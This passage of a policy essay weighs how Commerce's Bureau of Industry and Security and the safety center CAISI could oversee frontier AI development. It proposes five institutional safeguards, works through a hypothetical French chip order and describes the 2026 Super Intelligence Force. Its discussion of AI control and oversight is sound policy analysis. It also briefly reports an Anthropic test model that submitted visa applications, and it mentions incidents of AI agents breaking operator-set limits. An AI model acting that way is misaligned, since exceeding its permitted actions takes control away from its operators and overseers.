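Anthropic has begun to draft such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and the companies probably know more about them than Commerce does. Selznick's argument suggests that Commerce's dependence on the companies' knowledge will shape the standard. The proposal already includes the comparison with existing tools on which Anthropic based its case against the order.

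Commerce also treated similar cases differently, or at least gave no reasons that would let anyone check whether it had. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should consult officials before a release and accept whatever limits the officials propose. That might make some releases safer, but it would also give officials influence over developers without a rule that Congress, a court or a rival company could examine.

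## Ways to protect a safety goal inside a security agency

One argument for giving the safety goal to export-control officials is that they can act quickly. Commerce could shut down two AI models within hours in June 2026 because it already had a legal instrument that binds a company immediately. The export lawyer Loveless made this argument in defense of the June order. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also pointed to the government's existing powers, though he was talking about Chinese companies renting chips. Another argument is that BIS knows more and more about where large numbers of chips are and who uses them, and a new agency would have to collect much of the same information from the same suppliers.

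Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, he argues that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Toh was not discussing BIS, but his objection applies there too, because its license files are confidential and the courts can rarely review its decisions.

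BIS also lacks a domestic mandate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the White House's new AI task force had no durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. BIS would have the same weakness if it tried to restrain American developers by letter.

Security officials also feel pressure to favor national companies in a race. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the task force, said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that being first would help the United States deal with AI's risks. He may be right, but an official who believes this will nearly always consider slowing an American developer more dangerous than letting it continue.

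The arguments for BIS are mostly that it could find a training run and stop it quickly, while the objections are mostly that it might not judge the run fairly or still care about safety five years later. Congress could therefore create a stand-alone regulator, which is a separate question, or leave chip tracking with BIS and add protection for the judging. Five arrangements might provide that protection.

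### A separate office with its own money

Congress can set aside money for a named office and forbid the agency to spend it on anything else. The office's evaluators would then stay in their posts even when a new rule on China overwhelmed the licensing staff. BIS showed that it can build a new office quickly when it set up its communications office. The best evidence that separate funding matters comes from the Atomic Energy Commission, where reactor developers controlled the safety research budget until shortly before Congress split the agency in 1974.

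A safety office with its own budget line can still be short of money and lack a permanent leader. CAISI, which has its own staff outside BIS, receives $10 million a year, according to La Nación. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and about 4% of what BIS received for fiscal 2026. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director. CAISI now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

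A well-funded office could still fail if licensing officers did not have to consult it, because even excellent reviews by its evaluators might not affect any sale.

An observer could check how long the office had gone without a permanent head and how many of its funded posts were empty. A less obvious sign would be evaluators on loan to other parts of BIS. They would still appear in the safety budget while investigating Chinese shell companies, so Congress would have to ask separately how many were on loan.

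### A legal duty with its own measures

The Export Control Reform Act does not list preventing harm from careless AI development among its purposes. Congress could add this purpose and require BIS to report how well it prevents such harm. The law protecting the Coast Guard's older missions is the nearest precedent, though it protected ships and aircraft better than inspectors' skills. Congress should not simply reward the number of reviews, because that could draw effort away from work that is harder to measure (the multitask problem).

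One better measure of the safety office would be to pay independent specialists to try to break into the systems of developers it had approved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the developers approved by a poor office have a serious weakness, compared with a tenth of those approved by a good office, and that the specialists always find it. If they test eight developers, the chance that they find nothing is about 0.4% (0.5⁸) under the poor office and about 43% (0.9⁸) under the good one. Congress would learn much more from eight such tests than from a year without accidents.

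Break-in tests measure only security, and a model's behavior is harder to measure. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If an agent has to book a flight, for example, a tester who checks only whether the flight was booked may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

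Some measures would be easier to collect but would not help. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested using it to help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it could show how fast models are improving, but not how carefully a company trains them.

The duty could also fail if Congress worded it so that safety was one more objective for officials to weigh against the others, because they could then decide every time that competitiveness mattered more. A warning sign would be a growing number of completed reviews that almost never led a developer to change its plans. The same pattern could also mean that developers had become careful, but the break-in tests would help show which explanation was right.

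### A technical finding before action

In June, Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models without giving the company technical details. Congress could prevent a repeat by requiring CAISI to examine a developer's safeguards and sign a written finding before BIS acts. The Federation of American Scientists supports the general idea in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith.

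Requiring a CAISI finding before BIS can approve a large chip sale serves the safety goal better than requiring one before BIS can restrict a developer. If CAISI is slow or understaffed, requiring a finding for approval delays the sale, which gives chip makers a reason to lobby for more evaluators. Requiring one for a restriction would protect careless companies during the delay, so the rule should include an exception that lets BIS impose a short emergency restriction without a finding.

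The best evidence for this arrangement comes from the Army Corps of Engineers, where environmental specialists gained influence because a project without a sound assessment could lose in court. To put the same pressure on BIS, Congress would need to make licenses invalid if they were issued without a finding, and let someone challenge them in court.

CAISI already does some of the necessary technical work. With Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous.

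CAISI's work with two federal security agencies is more relevant to training. On October 16, 2026, they published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break the limits their operators set. Under these practices, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes, companies should watch any channel through which someone could copy a model's weights, and should start a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk. CAISI could use the practices as a starting point for its findings, though Merton would warn that officials might come to treat them as a checklist.

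The main danger is that CAISI would not be independent. It belongs to Commerce, whose secretary also oversees BIS and wants American companies to sell abroad. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Supporters think this could give the center more prominence and money, while critics fear officials could alter or soften its findings. The encryption case raises a different worry, because NIST had its own legal mandate but still depended on NSA's experts.

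An observer could check whether the findings mattered by comparing their dates with when officials first promised or announced a decision. If CAISI usually signed them afterward, or never disagreed with the secretary, the findings would be a formality.

### A vote that one department cannot block

Congress could let a committee, rather than a single Commerce official, decide disputed license cases, and give CAISI a vote on it alongside Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Any three of the five could then impose a safety condition or refuse a sale.

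Suppose CAISI supports a condition and each of the other four departments independently has some chance of supporting it. The table compares a majority vote with a rule that lets any department block the condition.

| Chance that each other department agrees | Condition passes by majority | Condition passes if any department can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | Less than 1% |
| 60% | 82% | 13% |

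The majority rule helps in both rows, but CAISI still needs support from other departments. If they all wanted the sale, CAISI would lose the vote.

The evidence from BIS is mixed. A majority of the committee can already add a company to the Entity List, but in the Megaspeed dispute that power did not lead to a listing while Commerce controlled the drafting. The rules should therefore also let any member draft the decision, and should impose a condition automatically if the committee misses its deadline. Otherwise a department that expected to lose could keep the case off the agenda.

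That tactic would leave evidence, such as proposals still without a vote after their deadline. Regular four-to-one votes against CAISI would suggest that safety concerns were represented but had no influence. The public cannot see either now because license cases are confidential, but BIS could publish totals for both without naming any company.

### Public reports and outside audits

Without GAO's audit of license conditions, the public would probably never have learned that BIS had removed conditions. But Commerce planned no further response, and auditors need Congress to act on the neglect they expose.

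They also need a published standard to compare decisions with. The White House said on August 3, 2026, that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the testing measures. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

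The administration has made more progress on audits of companies. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on controlling their models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

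These audits could reveal that a developer is careless, but they wouldn't show whether an agency is ignoring the problem. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, whereas GAO works for Congress. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check the results. That would help only if officials repeated some of the checks.

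A change of auditor soon after a critical report would be the clearest sign of failure at the companies. At BIS, it would be recommendations that stayed open for years, or figures that couldn't be compared because officials counted them differently each year.

### A large order from France

Suppose a French developer wants to buy 100,000 chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H100 for a single training run, and an American chip firm wants to sell them. The developer's security is weak. Dozens of contractors can access the computers that will hold the model's weights, and nobody monitors what they copy.

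Under the rules at the end of 2026, BIS would probably not require a license, because it does not require one for most close allies. No American official would then have to consider the developer's security. The five arrangements would matter only if Congress or BIS first required licenses for very large orders, even from allies. The table assumes that this requirement exists and that all five arrangements are in place.

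| Decision | Who makes it | How safety could be dropped | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sale need a license? | The chip firm, then BIS | The firm splits the order, or the developer rents chips from an American cloud company in France | A legal duty that covers linked orders and rented chips |
| Is the security good enough? | CAISI, with evaluators from the safety office | The evaluators have no time to visit, or the developer refuses to let them in | Separate money, and no license without a finding |
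| Should BIS approve the sale, refuse it or set conditions? | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and CAISI | The departments approve the sale and leave the repairs to a later promise | A majority vote, with the totals made public |
| Should the president overrule them? | The president | He approves the sale as part of a trade agreement | A published explanation, at most |
| Has the developer met the conditions? | The safety office and BIS enforcement | Officials remove a condition, or never return to check | An audit that counts every condition removed |

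In the vote, Commerce would probably warn that the developer could buy elsewhere, and the State Department would probably warn that a refusal would offend France. Defense would have good reason to side with CAISI, because Chinese spies could steal a badly guarded model. So the departments would be quite likely to demand better protection for the weights.

But the denial goal would be much of the reason. Now suppose the French developer guarded its weights perfectly but had barely tested whether the model would obey its operators. Defense would lose its strongest argument, and CAISI might have to persuade the other agencies by itself. We could learn more about an agency's commitment to safety from this case than from the first. Even in the first case, the safety goal could shrink unnoticed if officials asked only whether China could steal the model.

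The departments might compromise by releasing the chips in stages. With a first delivery of 20,000, the developer would need only about five months to do a training run large enough to pass the reporting threshold BIS proposed in 2024, and it could do so without fixing its security. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months, so the developer would have a reason to improve its security to get the rest. Someone on the committee would have to do this calculation, which is another argument for giving CAISI a vote.

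None of the arrangements would stop a president who wanted the sale. Congress could take the decision away from him, as it did with satellites in 1999, but officials might then have to apply a bad rule for many years. Requiring him to publish his reasons would be a weaker protection with less risk.

The separate office and the technical finding could still work for a developer in California, but only if Congress gave BIS or another agency power over domestic training.

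### The Super Intelligence Force and other proposals

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Clayton chairs the task force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other three as Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael of the Defense Department.

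According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to do its work. Its report to the president is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The group also commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". That last subject could include careless development.

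Under its charter, the task force is supposed to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a law would create a legal duty for developers where the accord relies on promises. The task force must also consider the harm that too much regulation could do. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that it would leave companies to manage most of the risk and would recommend improvements under existing powers. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

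The leaders have nevertheless warned companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is in charge of building an early-warning system, which would give the government useful information about accidents at American companies that BIS's license files would not contain. Without a published standard or new legal power, though, officials would have to rely on persuasion or another improvised order.

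Promotion is a prominent goal here too. President Trump said the task force would ensure that America continued to lead the world in the technology, and Kupor said the aim was to continue winning "responsibly". In October, the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases and work with Clayton's group. Its duties include advising on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

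Congress could go further than either group, though the Remote Access Security Act would not create a safety duty. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to such a duty. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days by law before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety work.

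A fixed waiting period has one advantage over all five arrangements because it applies even if officials do nothing. It would give CAISI time to study a model before the model influenced its successor. But it would not stop the French developer's run, since the period begins only after training. A neglectful agency could also let the company go ahead by not extending the period.

Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends too heavily on the regulator, whose motives Amodei hardly discusses. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep smaller rivals out. Neither man is a neutral judge, since Le Pogam's company might have to follow such rules and Amodei's might help write them. Still, Selznick's account of the Tennessee Valley Authority makes Le Pogam's worry reasonable, and it is one reason Congress, not the companies, should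 choose the auditors.

Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies. That makes hearings and demands for CAISI's unpublished reports more likely. A new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has rejected calls for more regulation.

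The task force's charter allows officials to extend its work beyond its report or transfer its functions to a government agency. If they chose BIS, it would have incident reports from American companies as well as its records of chips and customers. BIS would still need Congress to give it power over AI training in the United States.
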